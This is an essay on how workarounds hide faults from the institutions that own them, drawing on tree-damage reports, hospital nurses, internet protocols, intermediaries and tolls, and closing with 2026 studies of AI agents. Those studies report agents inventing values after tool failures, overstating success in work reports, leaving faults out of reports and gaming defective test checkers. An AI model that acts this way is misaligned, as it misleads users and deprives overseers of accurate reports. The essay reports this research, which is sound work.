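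The method relies on duplicate reports. The first report of a damaged tree establishes that the problem exists. The researchers then count further reports of the same tree until the department inspects it or works on it, for up to 100 days. The reporting rate, *λ*, is the number of further reports divided by the number of days. For example, if the department inspects ten damaged trees 20 days after each was first reported, the waiting time totals 200 days. If 40 further reports arrive before the inspections, the rate is 40/200, or 0.2 reports per tree per day.

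If people report a tree at the same rate before and after the first report, the average wait for that first report is 1/*λ*, here five days. The chance that nobody reports the tree within *T* days is e^(−*λT*), or about 14% for ten days. The full model adjusts for the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the neighbourhood. It also accounts for requests that nobody would repeat, such as one to prune a particular tree.

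The table gives the average delays that Liu and colleagues estimated for typical trees in two boroughs, and the chance each delay implies of hearing nothing in 100 days.

| Problem | Average delay, Manhattan | Average delay, Queens | No report in 100 days, Manhattan | No report in 100 days, Queens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, such as a dangerous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
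| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days | 0.2% | 4% |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days | 41% | 64% |

Researchers could check the model's estimates against Tropical Storm Isaias, which damaged trees all over the city at a known time. When it struck on 4 August 2020, the department received 15,266 requests in a day, compared with the usual 200 or so. The correlation between estimated and real delays was 0.88 when the researchers grouped similar incidents, but only 0.20 for individual incidents. The method is therefore better at comparing neighbourhoods than at dating the damage to a particular tree.

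Because the average delay is 1/*λ*, halving the reporting rate doubles the delay. That would add about two days for a dangerous tree in Manhattan and more than seven months for a root problem in Queens.

Liu and colleagues suggest applying the method to software bugs, which different users can also report independently. The method could help test whether AI agents are silencing complaints. A fall in the total number of bug reports is not enough to show this. If duplicate reports of each known bug also arrive more slowly than they used to for similar bugs, then probably either people have become less likely to report the bugs they find, or fewer people are encountering them.

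### Knowing about a fault and leaving it

The slowest part of a repair can come after the complaint. In the Bronx, residents reported the most dangerous trees quickly, but the city was slow to deal with them. Even after an inspector had examined such a tree and rated its risk, nothing changed until a crew came. In Manhattan and Brooklyn, the crew typically came about a day after the inspection. Liu and colleagues concluded that cutting the wait for crews in the Bronx, Queens and Staten Island would do much to reduce the inequality between boroughs.

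Further complaints could still help a tree the department already knew about, because the department gave priority to problems with more reports, even though a tenth report of the same broken branch adds no new information. Quiet neighbourhoods are therefore at a double disadvantage, because the city hears about their trees later and each tree has fewer reports to move it up the queue.

Some faults persist despite repeated complaints. Skovoroda, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring serial patterns in negative hotel reviews*, analysed 80,521 negative reviews on Booking.com and found that, for eleven aspects of a stay, current complaints predicted future ones. A manager may know from a hundred reviews that thin walls are the problem and still decide that losing a few bookings is cheaper than rebuilding. In public services, Healthwatch found little evidence that the NHS systematically used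 complaints to improve care. Even among complaints made on social media, 43% in the US got no result, up from 32% in 2022, according to Customer Care Measurement & Consulting's *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (2025).

An institution that ignores complaints loses less when they stop. The first premise, that institutions depend on complaints to discover many of their faults, may be true and still matter little in this case, because the institution doesn't act on the faults it learns about.

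### Which institutions would lose most

If passengers stopped complaining about delays, an airline would still have its record of every flight. It would feel less pressure, but in most cities unhappy passengers could choose a competitor. A hotel depends more on its guests to learn about problems, because its manager doesn't sleep in the rooms. But guests can go elsewhere too, and falling bookings would give the manager a reason to investigate. New York's residents can't easily switch to another parks department, but the city can send inspectors to check its trees and streets.

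The housing office whose form doesn't save people's answers has none of these protections. Claimants can't apply to a rival office, so the bad form costs the office no income. If the office counts only completed applications, its figures look the same whether a claim took ten minutes or an hour. Staff see the finished claim but not the blank page that appeared when the claimant pressed "back". The office can get knowledge of the fault, a diagnosis and pressure to act only from claimants' complaints. If claimants' agents quietly re-enter the lost answers, the only evidence of the fault may be in the agents' traces, which the office does not hold.

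A free manual for an old software release is in a similar position, because the developers lose nothing when a reader gives up on it. They could find its errors by running every example again, but they may have no reason to try unless a reader complains.

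## What workarounds did to learning before AI

Cases from before AI agents can test the second premise, that workarounds suppress the signals institutions learn from. Hospital nurses work around faults every day, and researchers have observed them and counted how often they tell anyone about the faults.

### Nurses who fetched their own linen

An oncology nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen for her patients' beds. She took some from another unit, along with a few extra sets for her colleagues. This took only a few minutes, and the patients got clean beds. But the other unit now had less linen, and the people who supplied it did not learn that they had sent her unit too little.

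*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) describes this case in a study of 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The researchers observed the nurses for 239 hours and saw 194 failures, about one every 75 minutes. Twenty-eight were errors, such as a nurse forgetting a patient's medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were what the researchers called problems, in which a nurse could not do a task as planned because something was missing, broken, late or in the way. For example, medicines had not arrived, or a diabetic patient had received an ordinary meal. Few of these problems would have been technically hard to prevent.

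In first-order problem solving, or a workaround, a worker gets what is needed to finish the task and leaves the cause of the problem alone. In second-order problem solving, the worker also does something about the cause. Tucker and Edmondson defined this broadly, counting anything that drew attention to the problem, such as mentioning it to a manager. Even so, the nurses did it for only 7% of the problems. They worked around the other 93% without telling anyone or looking into the cause.

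In one of the exceptions, a new intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to the oncology unit without taking him out of his specialised bed, which intensive care needed back. The oncology nurse could have just returned the bed, but she also phoned the intensive-care manager. She said she didn't want to get anyone in trouble, then explained what had happened so that the manager could tell the new nurse.

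Most nurses had good reasons to keep quiet. They lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to these problems and had no spare time to trace the causes. In the interviews, 70% said their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions on their own, and asking for help could make a nurse look incompetent. Working around a problem was also satisfying, because it helped a patient. When nurses needed help, they tended to ask someone they were close to, who was often not the person best placed to fix the fault.

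The causes also tended to lie outside the unit. In 91% of the problems, information or materials had failed to reach the nurse properly, often from another department. A single nurse could easily miss the pattern. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) about security tags that kept falling off infants and towels that always ran short on three-day weekends. The towel shortage would look like the result of a busy shift to a nurse working one of those weekends, and someone would have to compare several months of shortages to spot the ordering mistake.

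Tucker and Edmondson describe the result as a balancing loop that only appears to keep the hospital in balance. When a problem blocks a task, the nurse removes the obstacle for that patient and continues working. But the cause remains and produces more obstacles. Nurses spend time on those too, so they have less time to deal with causes. Eventually, exhaustion makes them even less likely to try.

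Part of the cost never appeared in the hospitals' accounts. Nine out of ten nurses whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed on afterwards without pay, for 45 minutes on average. Eventually some nurses burn out and leave, and their leaving gives the hospital a late and rather uninformative warning. AI agents don't get tired, so an institution whose users rely on them would not get even that warning.

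The study has limits. Most of the hospitals had a reputation for excellent nursing, and about a third of the observation took place in one small hospital. The observers could have missed reports that nurses made after their shifts. Tucker and Edmondson also didn't compare hospitals that heard about more problems with hospitals that heard about fewer, so their loops are an interpretation of what they saw.

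Even at a reporting rate of 7%, frequent problems should have reached someone fairly soon. If nurses meet the same shortage 30 times and each has an independent 7% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.93³⁰, or 89%. Some problems may never have been mentioned because everyone regarded them as normal. Workarounds reduced the number of reports, but managers also failed to act on some of the reports they got. One nurse recalled that colleagues used to suggest changes but had stopped because no one seemed to listen. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, which summarises an earlier paper by Tucker and colleagues, mentions only one instance in which anyone changed the system to prevent a problem from recurring.

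Tucker and Edmondson argue that the remedy starts with managers, who have to be present on the unit, make it safe to speak up and act on what they hear. Tucker and Edmondson also argue that the best employee for a hospital that wants to learn is a "noisy complainer", who deals with the immediate problem and then tells both the manager and the supply department. It would be reasonable to design AI agents to do the same.

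### Software that accepted other software's mistakes

Computers on the internet exchange messages according to protocols, sets of rules that anyone can implement in software. Early designers knew that their written rules would be imperfect and that programmers would interpret them differently, so they advised programmers to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". This advice is now known as the robustness principle. A program that follows it tries to process slightly malformed messages from other computers.

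This helped the early internet grow, because people could start using a protocol before all its details were right, but it caused trouble later. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413) that errors accumulate when software silently accepts them. They wrote the document for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical development. They object to software that guesses what a faulty message meant or drops it without telling the sender, but not to software that survives crashes and attacks.

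One of their examples concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It shows how a bug in some servers turned into a rule for everyone else:

1. A browser opens a TLS connection with a message called a ClientHello. The message can include extensions, which are optional items that may come in any order. Each extension has a label, a length and some content, and an extension with a length of zero is empty.
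2. Some server software had a bug. If the last extension in the message was empty, the server closed the connection, although the message was correct.
3. Many websites ran these servers. A browser that followed the rules could fail to connect to them, and its users would probably blame the browser.
4. The makers of browsers and similar software adapted their programs so that the last extension always had some content.
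5. The connections then worked, so the people running the servers no longer saw failures that might have led them to the bug. Anyone writing a new browser had to find out about the bug and include the same workaround.

Thomson and Schinazi observe that a widely used protocol tends to settle into one of two stable states. If most existing software is strict, a new program that breaks the rules fails at once, and its programmer has to fix it before release. If most software is tolerant, the faulty program works, and the next programmer has to tolerate its fault as well. Moving from the tolerant state to the strict one is hard because the first browser to reject a common error would fail on websites that work in every other browser, and its users could switch.

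Their remedy is to make errors visible to the people who can fix them. A program that receives a faulty message should stop and send back an explanation. Programs do this in QUIC, a newer protocol, and the error messages helped programmers improve their software. A protocol's maintainers should also keep correcting its written rules. After neglecting HTTP, the protocol for fetching web pages, its maintainers had to work out how existing software behaved before they could make the specification useful again.

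This evidence comes from engineers' experience and examples, and it doesn't include a count of how many bugs became permanent because other software tolerated them. Engineers also disagreed about how widely the advice applies, and the board's approval was "broad but not unanimous". David (2022), in *draft-iab-protocol-maintenance-09*, told a mailing list that the authors had shifted the emphasis from the robustness principle to maintenance after discussion at a standards meeting. The advice also depends on people being able to update their software. Rejecting faulty messages from a device that can never be updated cuts off its owner without getting anything repaired.

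Nurses have to repeat their workaround, fetching linen again at the next shortage, but a browser maker writes the TLS workaround once and then hardly notices it. The browser maker therefore has less reason to keep pressing for a repair.

### Helpers who made long procedures pay

A government office can profit from a slow procedure, whereas a hospital's supply department gains nothing from a shortage. People in Brazil often hire a *despachante* to deal with government offices for them. *Dispatchers* (Fredriksson, 2008) cites World Bank figures that starting a firm there took 18 steps and 152 days. But small and medium-sized clothing firms reported that they had mostly paid a despachante one fee and had their papers in order after about 50 days.

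Fredriksson, an economist, developed this into a model of how such helpers change what officials want, published in its final form in 2014. IGC's *Bureaucracy intermediaries, corruption and red tape*, Fredriksson's own summary for the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, and Fredriksson (2013), in *Bureaucracy Intermediaries, Corruption and Red Tape*, an earlier version of the article, give its main assumptions:

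- A licence benefits the people who get it. They can go through the regular procedure, bribe an official or pay an intermediary.
- Intermediaries are useful because they save time. In this model they do not get licences for people who fail to qualify.
- Officials are corrupt and want a share of what applicants gain by saving time.
- Officials can make the procedure longer or more complicated.

If the procedure stays the same, people who use intermediaries are better off than they would be without intermediaries or corruption. The clothing firms reported this benefit. But if officials can choose how much red tape to create, they create more when intermediaries exist than when people can only bribe them directly. Applicants are then worse off than with direct bribery alone.

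An example with invented figures shows why officials might want a longer procedure. Suppose an applicant would pay a helper up to £15 to save the time each office visit takes. If the procedure takes four visits, the applicant would pay up to £60 to avoid them. If officials add two more visits, the applicant would pay up to £90, leaving more money for the helper and the officials to share.

The 2008 paper, which makes somewhat different assumptions, also shows where this stops. In it, each step has an official cost and takes time. As long as some applicants still go through the procedure themselves, the profits of corrupt officials and helpers rise in proportion to *n* × *t*, where *n* is the number of steps and *t* is the time each one takes. Once the procedure is so long that everyone who wants a licence uses a helper, further steps mostly raise the price and drive people to do without a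 licence, so officials want a procedure that is tedious but not impossible.

The result depends on how officials collect their bribes. The 2008 paper assumes that they can take them only through helpers. When Fredriksson briefly considered officials who could also take bribes directly, officials no longer profited from extra steps, although helpers still could. The later model allows direct bribes and reaches the opposite conclusion about officials. *Intermediaries and corruption* (Hasker and Okten, 2008) presents a separate model in which intermediaries also make the effects of corruption worse.

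Outside the models, Fredriksson found signs in Brazil and India that intermediaries and complicated procedures go together, but complicated procedures would attract intermediaries even if officials had no part in it. A study of driving licences in Delhi by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, which the 2008 paper cites, gives more direct evidence of the mechanism. Officials there failed applicants regardless of how well they drove, which encouraged people to hire agents. Brookings' *Does bribery speed up bureaucracy* reports that firms asked for bribes by officials waited about 1.5 times as long for construction permits as similar firms. This fits the idea that officials use delay to extract money, but it concerns bribery in general rather than intermediaries.

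The mechanism applies to AI agents only in part. An office earns nothing when an agent saves someone time by filling in a form, so its officials have no financial reason to make the form worse. But a company could profit from its own bad service if it sells a faster way around it. For example, a company that charges agents for direct access to its booking system could earn more when its public website is hard to use.

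### A faster office and a careless eye test

In 1997 the state of São Paulo began opening centres called Poupatempo, or "save time", to give people a better official route. Each centre brought several authorities together in one building. The old offices stayed open, which may have reduced resistance from people who earned money from them. In Fredriksson's model, a fast official alternative makes intermediaries less valuable and weakens the incentive to create red tape in the old offices.

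Fredriksson (2019), in *One Stop Shops for Public Services*, measured how 16 new centres affected driving-licence renewals. Before they opened, a renewal in those areas took about five hours and five return trips on average. The centres cut the time by more than a third and the trips by 40%, compared with places that did not get one.

It did nothing to improve the compulsory medical examination. Of the eight checks the rules required, doctors nearly always tested eyesight but made on average only 2.8 of the other seven. A third of drivers said their examination had lasted five minutes or less. Doctors were paid per examination, so they earned more by hurrying, and many drivers were happy to finish quickly. Fredriksson concluded that neither speed nor customer satisfaction was a good guide for managing this part of the service. Waiting and extra trips had annoyed people, but a careless examination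 saved them time, so they had no reason to complain about it.

### Tolls that drivers stopped noticing

Friction can also remind people of what they are paying. The economist Milton Friedman came to regret helping introduce income-tax withholding in the United States during the Second World War, because people notice a tax less when their employer deducts it. *E-ZTAX*, a 2009 article by Finkelstein, tested a similar idea on toll roads, where electronic collection let drivers pay without handing over cash.

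Electronic payment made drivers less aware of the toll. In 2007 Finkelstein surveyed 214 people who had driven to an antiques show on the Massachusetts Turnpike. Of those who had paid electronically, 85% gave the wrong toll, compared with 31% of those who had paid cash. In a separate survey of regular users of crossings between New Jersey and New York, 83% of electronic payers and 40% of cash payers gave the wrong toll. The electronic payers who got it wrong tended to guess too high, so they had not come to think of the road as cheap.

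Finkelstein then collected the toll histories of 123 roads, bridges and tunnels, covering an average of about 50 years each. By 2005, 87 of them had introduced electronic collection. Because they did so in different years, Finkelstein could compare how each facility's tolls changed before and after the introduction, while allowing for changes that affected all facilities in the same year.

Once a facility had electronic collection, its toll rose about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would have. The average increase over the whole period was 2% a year. Electronic payments took about 14 years to reach their usual level of 60%, and an extra 1.5% a year compounds to about 23% over that time. Finkelstein estimates that tolls at that stage were 20% to 40% higher than they would have been with cash collection alone.

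Tolls had not risen unusually in the years before electronic collection, which suggests that authorities did not introduce it because they were already planning to charge more. Tolls also rose faster at facilities that never gave electronic payers a discount, so authorities were not just recovering the discounts many of them offered. Two other findings fit the idea that drivers were noticing tolls less. Before electronic collection, a 10% toll increase reduced traffic by about 0.6%, and this small response shrank as more drivers paid electronically. Authorities had also tended to avoid raising tolls in election years, and this tendency weakened under electronic collection.

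The parallel with AI agents is only partial, because the study concerns attention to a price. A toll isn't a fault, and the authority knows how much it charges, so when drivers stop noticing, it loses no information but is under somewhat less pressure to keep tolls down. Drivers also still pay the whole toll, whereas someone whose agent deals with a bad form avoids most of the trouble. A higher toll can be good policy if it pays for the road or reduces congestion, while a broken form benefits nobody who has to use it. The study does support one step in the argument about agents, that an institution may behave differently once people stop noticing the burden it puts on them.

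### A workaround that became the rule

Some workarounds lead to a better design. The management scholar Eric von Hippel used the term "lead users" for people who have a need before most others and build their own solution, which a manufacturer may later adopt. Something similar happened with BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange information about which parts of the internet they can reach.

When a route changes, a BGP router sends its neighbours an update, and they may pass parts of it on without checking them. A router can therefore receive an invalid value from a neighbour that did not create it. Under the 2006 rules, a router that received an invalid update had to reset its whole connection with the neighbour that sent it. Many makers of router software did not follow this rule, and in many networks routers treated only the affected route as withdrawn and kept the connection open.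 In 2015 the standards community added this practice to the official rules, with precise instructions for different kinds of error.

Thomson and Schinazi use BGP to show why a protocol should define exactly how to handle errors. Before 2015 each router maker could choose its own way of tolerating a bad update, so a network could not be sure how its neighbours would respond. Under the new rules, routers still tolerated bad updates, but in a predictable way. Here the fault was in the original rule, and the workaround was an early version of the fix.

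### What separates the two outcomes

The owner of a fault can find out about it by seeing the workaround, but some workarounds are hidden from the owner. The linen nurse's walk left no record with the people who supplied the linen, and a server received an ordinary message from a browser that had adapted to its bug. But intensive care noticed that the specialised bed was missing. The manager then knew that something had gone wrong, but didn't know what until the oncology nurse called.

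If the owner can't see the workaround, someone has to report the fault, and they need a reason to do so. One reason is a recurring burden, the *n* × *w* in the earlier calculation of when a complaint is worth making. The burden on browser makers largely ended once they had changed their programs. Nurses faced theirs on every shift, but it was spread in small pieces over many people, so no single incident seemed worth pursuing.

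The person who works around a fault also needs a way to reach whoever is responsible for it. The oncology nurse could call the manager of intensive care directly. A nurse without linen at night would have had to find out who was responsible and then persuade another department to change its deliveries. Browser makers faced a bug on many servers run by different people. The engineers who handle BGP errors could reach the right people more easily, because the community that maintains the protocol includes people who write and run its software.

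| Case | Could the owner see the workaround? | Did the cost recur for the person using it? | Could that person reach the owner? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing linen | No | Yes, in small amounts | With difficulty | The supplier did not find out |
| Child in the wrong bed | Partly, as a missing bed | It could have | Yes, by telephone | The nurse reported the cause |
| Faulty TLS servers | No | Hardly, after one change | Often not | The bug became an unwritten rule |
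| Strict BGP rule | Yes | Yes, with each bad update | Yes, through the standards process | The workaround became the written rule |

These conditions come from a few cases, and other explanations are possible. The BGP engineers may have succeeded mainly because their workaround was better than the rule, whereas nobody would want fetching linen from another unit to become official policy. The conditions also assume that the owner wants to repair the fault. In Fredriksson's model, corrupt officials already know their procedure is tedious and profit from it, so a report would not help.

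An AI agent can change all three conditions at once. It reduces the recurring burden on its user and makes the workaround look like normal use to the provider, much as an adapted browser looks normal to a faulty server. But it could also make the owner easier to reach, since an agent that can fill in a broken form can usually find where to report the fault.

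## Whether AI agents report the faults they meet

The third premise is that AI agents work around faults without reporting them to anyone who could repair them. Reporting can fail at three points. The agent may not notice the fault, meaning that nothing it later writes or does treats the fault as a problem. It may notice the fault but not tell the user about it. Or it may tell the user, but no report reaches the fault's owner, the person or organisation able to repair it.

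Experiments published between August and November 2026 measured one or more of these steps. Most of them stopped at the user.

### Working around an outdated line

Mehtiyev and colleagues studied Pyflow and two other real projects, each with one outdated line in its instruction file. In Pyflow, the line gave a test command. In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, it gave the location of a file. In aghub, a Rust project, it gave the steps for adding a component. They prepared 22 bugs across the three projects. Agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed each bug several times with the line left outdated, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. The agents' only prompt was a bug report.

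Agents used an outdated line when their task led them to it. They used pyflow's outdated command in 78 of 80 runs and aghub's outdated steps in 55 of 80, but they used cog's outdated location in none of 84 runs, because no task required that file. In 130 of the 133 runs where agents used an outdated line, they still found the right place, usually within a few steps. They also fixed the bug in nearly every run, so someone who looked only at the results would have seen no sign of the fault.

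In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs, the agent ran the outdated command at least once without testing anything. Claude Code, the program through which the models worked, marked none of these attempts as errors, because trimming the output had hidden the failure. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests at all, which never happened with the corrected command. Sonnet took 7.8 actions per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference.

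The agent's final report mentioned the outdated line in 21 of the 133 encounters (16%). Most of these mentions came from Sonnet in pyflow, and they depended on when it ran the outdated command. When the bug report named the broken function, Sonnet usually ran the command to check its fix, and it mentioned the problem in 17 of 20 runs. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet ran the command early to reproduce the bug, and it mentioned the problem in none of 20 runs. Sonnet was probably more likely to report a failed check because the failure affected whether it could say that its fix worked.

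None of the 21 reports suggested correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The agents could recognise outdated documentation. In 22 of its 120 runs on aghub, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the file in its final report, often adding that it had left them alone because they were unrelated to the bug. Many programmers would want an agent to stay within its task like this, but it could still suggest a correction in one sentence.

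The traces would not have made up for the missing reports. Before using the outdated path, agents cited the instruction file as its source in only 2 of the 133 encounters. A maintainer reading the other traces would see a command fail but have to work out where it came from.

### Reporting a conflict but following the wrong side

An instruction file can also give outdated rules about how to write code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For example, a file might require `print` for messages when every existing module used a logging system. Two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, added a feature to each project. Each agent did this twice with the ordinary setup and twice with one extra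 sentence in the user's own instruction file, for a total of 320 runs.

Without the extra sentence, the agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned a conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 final replies, but Codex CLI mentioned one in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

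Xu and Wu attribute the agents' obedience to how the instruction file and the existing code reach the model. Claude Code and Codex CLI both put the instruction file into a user message, so the model receives it as an instruction. The existing code arrives as tool output, and only when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output because a web page or a file might contain hidden text meant to take control of the agent. A line such as "use `print`" may have accurately described the code when someone wrote it, but because it is worded as a command, this training gives it priority even after the code has changed.

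The extra sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply. With it, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. This fits Xu and Wu's explanation but doesn't prove it, since a direct order to follow the code might work whatever caused the original behaviour. The result is stronger evidence that agents report conflicts when asked to, since Codex CLI reported them in 2 of 80 runs without the extra sentence and in all 80 with it.

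A report can still identify the wrong fault. In one reply, Claude Code wrote that the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", the project's instruction file, when it was the file that was outdated. A user who trusted this diagnosis might change working code to match the file, though the report would at least give a user who knew the project a reason to check the file.

The same model in the same program named the conflict in almost every run of Xu and Wu's experiment, but mentioned the outdated line in only 17 of the 71 encounters that Mehtiyev and colleagues recorded for it. The most likely reason is that Xu and Wu's conflicts affected the code the agent handed over, where a reviewer would see `print` next to the logging calls and wonder why. In pyflow and aghub, the agent had already dealt with the obstacle, which left no mark on the finished work. If this explanation is right, agents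 are least likely to mention the faults they work around most completely.

### Faults that look like normal answers

An agent can report only the faults it notices. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured noticing separately from reporting by introducing faults into simulated services for travel booking, share trading and other tasks. In some runs, a tool returned an error because it had timed out, been removed or had an input renamed. In others, it returned a normal-looking but wrong answer, such as a number 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing. Six models attempted 24 tasks over 1,920 runs.

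Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an error message and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of the runs in which the call had succeeded, so some of these reactions were probably general caution. A second model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether it had noticed the fault. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it would therefore be counted as not noticing, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

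Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without the extra reasoning, though they changed their plans more often afterwards.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in real commercial services. One service let users search for people by job level and company size. A search for `vp` returned 28,417 people, while the same search for `vice_president` returned none because the service did not recognise that term. The service marked both searches as successful. To an agent, the empty result looked as if no vice presidents worked at companies of that size.

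The researchers gave twelve models ordinary requests that involved a filter of this kind. The filter's description gave one example of a permitted value, although the service accepted at least 17 others. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a value the service did not recognise. The researchers also let the models continue to a final answer, and 94 of these longer runs ended with an empty result. The agent tried another value in only 11 of those 94 runs and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94, it told the user that no such people existed, sometimes with a caution, and in 12% it made up a figure.

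The service's owner could repair this fault by adding the permitted values to the part of the description that software can check. When the researchers made that change, the failures fell from 88 of 88 to none of 89. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services, and note that the results reflect badly on the services it offers.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on 30 tasks with real files and databases and introduced nine kinds of fault. In the 2,100 runs with a fault, the agent gave a correct answer in 45.6%, admitted it had no result in 37.1% and stated a false answer as fact in 17.3%. In one run, the agent read only half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

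The false answers came mainly from faults that gave the agent something plausible to use. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a false answer. When the computer refused access to a file, 15.3% ended in a false answer and 78.1% in an admission of failure. In another comparison, the researchers changed only what the tool returned, and false answers made up 35.2% of runs with partial data and 16.0% of runs with a plain refusal.

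The 45.6% of runs with correct answers may matter more to the argument about lost complaints than those with false answers, because a user with the right answer has no reason to complain. These runs include successful workarounds, and the researchers did not record whether the agent mentioned the fault.

An agent can also correct a fault without recognizing it as one. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to approve a mathematical proof with one defective step. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the step with the correct condition and did not mention the change. The restated proof was valid, so the model had no remaining fault to report. People similarly fill in a missing word as they read, without noticing that it is missing. An agent that filled a gap in a manual this way could write working code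 with no sign in its output that the manual was wrong.

### What reaches the user

Agents are much more truthful about a failure when the tool reports it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Each question asked for a value that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a particular account, and the tool always failed. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value the tool had not supplied, presented an unusable value from the tool as real, or blamed a nonexistent rule.

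Overall, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. None were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success and replaced the value with the word "REDACTED". Users are therefore more likely to hear about a service's failures if the service marks them clearly.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Six models were shown a record of a tool that had plainly failed, and they still claimed success in 22.8% of their answers. But most of the scenarios also put pressure on the model. Some told it to choose between fixed options that didn't include "unknown", and others asked it to conceal the failure. The first three models tested falsely claimed success 85% of the time in the forced-choice scenarios, but almost never when the request was neutral, was urgent or hinted at the expected answer. The 22.8% therefore reflects requests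 that discourage honesty more than it reflects ordinary use. Different scenarios tested different kinds of pressure, so differences between the tasks could also explain some of the gap.

The evidence from real working sessions is less reassuring. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from coding agents to developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them, 69.3% had overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database problem, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user.

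A report can also leave out a fault even if every sentence in it is true. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured these omissions on 37 coding tasks. They used the full records of the tasks to produce 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as what had failed and which risks remained. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions about their own work correctly. A model that had read only the agents' reports to the user answered 52.0% correctly, compared with 92.7% when it had the full record.

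In one task on Django, a system for building websites, the agent found that a password change could cause a server error for some users on a second device. It did not explain in its progress reports when this would happen. Many of the questions concerned details a user wouldn't need, but the gap was still about 36 percentage points for questions that two models both rated relevant to a supervisor.

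More than half of the gap came from things that the reports mentioned in too little detail. A maintainer can do little to repair a fault from a note that "some tests needed a different path". The reader who wrote to PostgreSQL's developers about `HH` included the error message and the correction, and one line like that in an agent's report would have been enough.

### From the user to the owner

Whether telling the user about a fault is enough depends on who the user is. A pyflow developer who learns about the outdated command can correct it in a minute. A user whose agent finds an error in PostgreSQL's manual has to find the correction form and fill it in, even though their own task is already finished. In the experiment with commercial services, the agents' answers went to a user who could not change the service's description.

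*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) came closest to measuring how often agents report faults to an owner. Eight models worked on nine programming problems whose automatic checkers were defective, for example because they rejected some correct solutions. The agents expressed concern about the checker or its data in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of the 1,800 runs, but mentioned it in their submitted answer in only 11.8%.

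In some runs, the agents also had a tool for reporting such problems to an independent authority. They used it in 16.4% of runs when it was the only addition, and in 26.4% when they also had a written policy against cheating on the tests. Of the 154 reports they sent, 153 correctly identified the defect. The instructions told the agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so agents without that encouragement might use the tool less.

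The accuracy of the reports is promising, but the agents had the tool only on defective problems, so the experiment could not measure how often they would send false alarms about sound ones. Maintainers would need to know this, since the agents in Kraishan's study treated more than a quarter of successful results as problems.

Maintainers of at least some large projects act on accurate reports. *READU* (2026) presents a tool that detects errors in the introductory files of software projects, and sent the tool's findings to six projects. Spring Boot's maintainers confirmed and fixed all 17 reports they received, and TensorFlow's did the same with all 5. Linux's maintainers confirmed all 22 of theirs and had fixed 4. The study grouped related findings and kept no more than two unconfirmed reports open per project at a time, which an agent acting alone might not do.

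The table shows which steps each of the ten main studies measured.

| Study | Noticing | Telling the user | Telling the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehtiyev and colleagues | Partly, from the agent's later actions | Yes | Only edits and suggested corrections |
| Xu and Wu | Not separately | Yes | No |
| Kraishan | Yes | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Partly, from repeated searches | Yes | No |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Partly, from repeated attempts | Only when the agent got no correct answer | No |
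| Sethi and colleagues | Not separately | Yes | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | No, the model saw the failure | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Yes, as the truth of its claims | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Partly, by questioning the agent | Yes | No |
| Gomez | Yes, from visible reasoning and comments | Yes | Yes, through a simulated channel |

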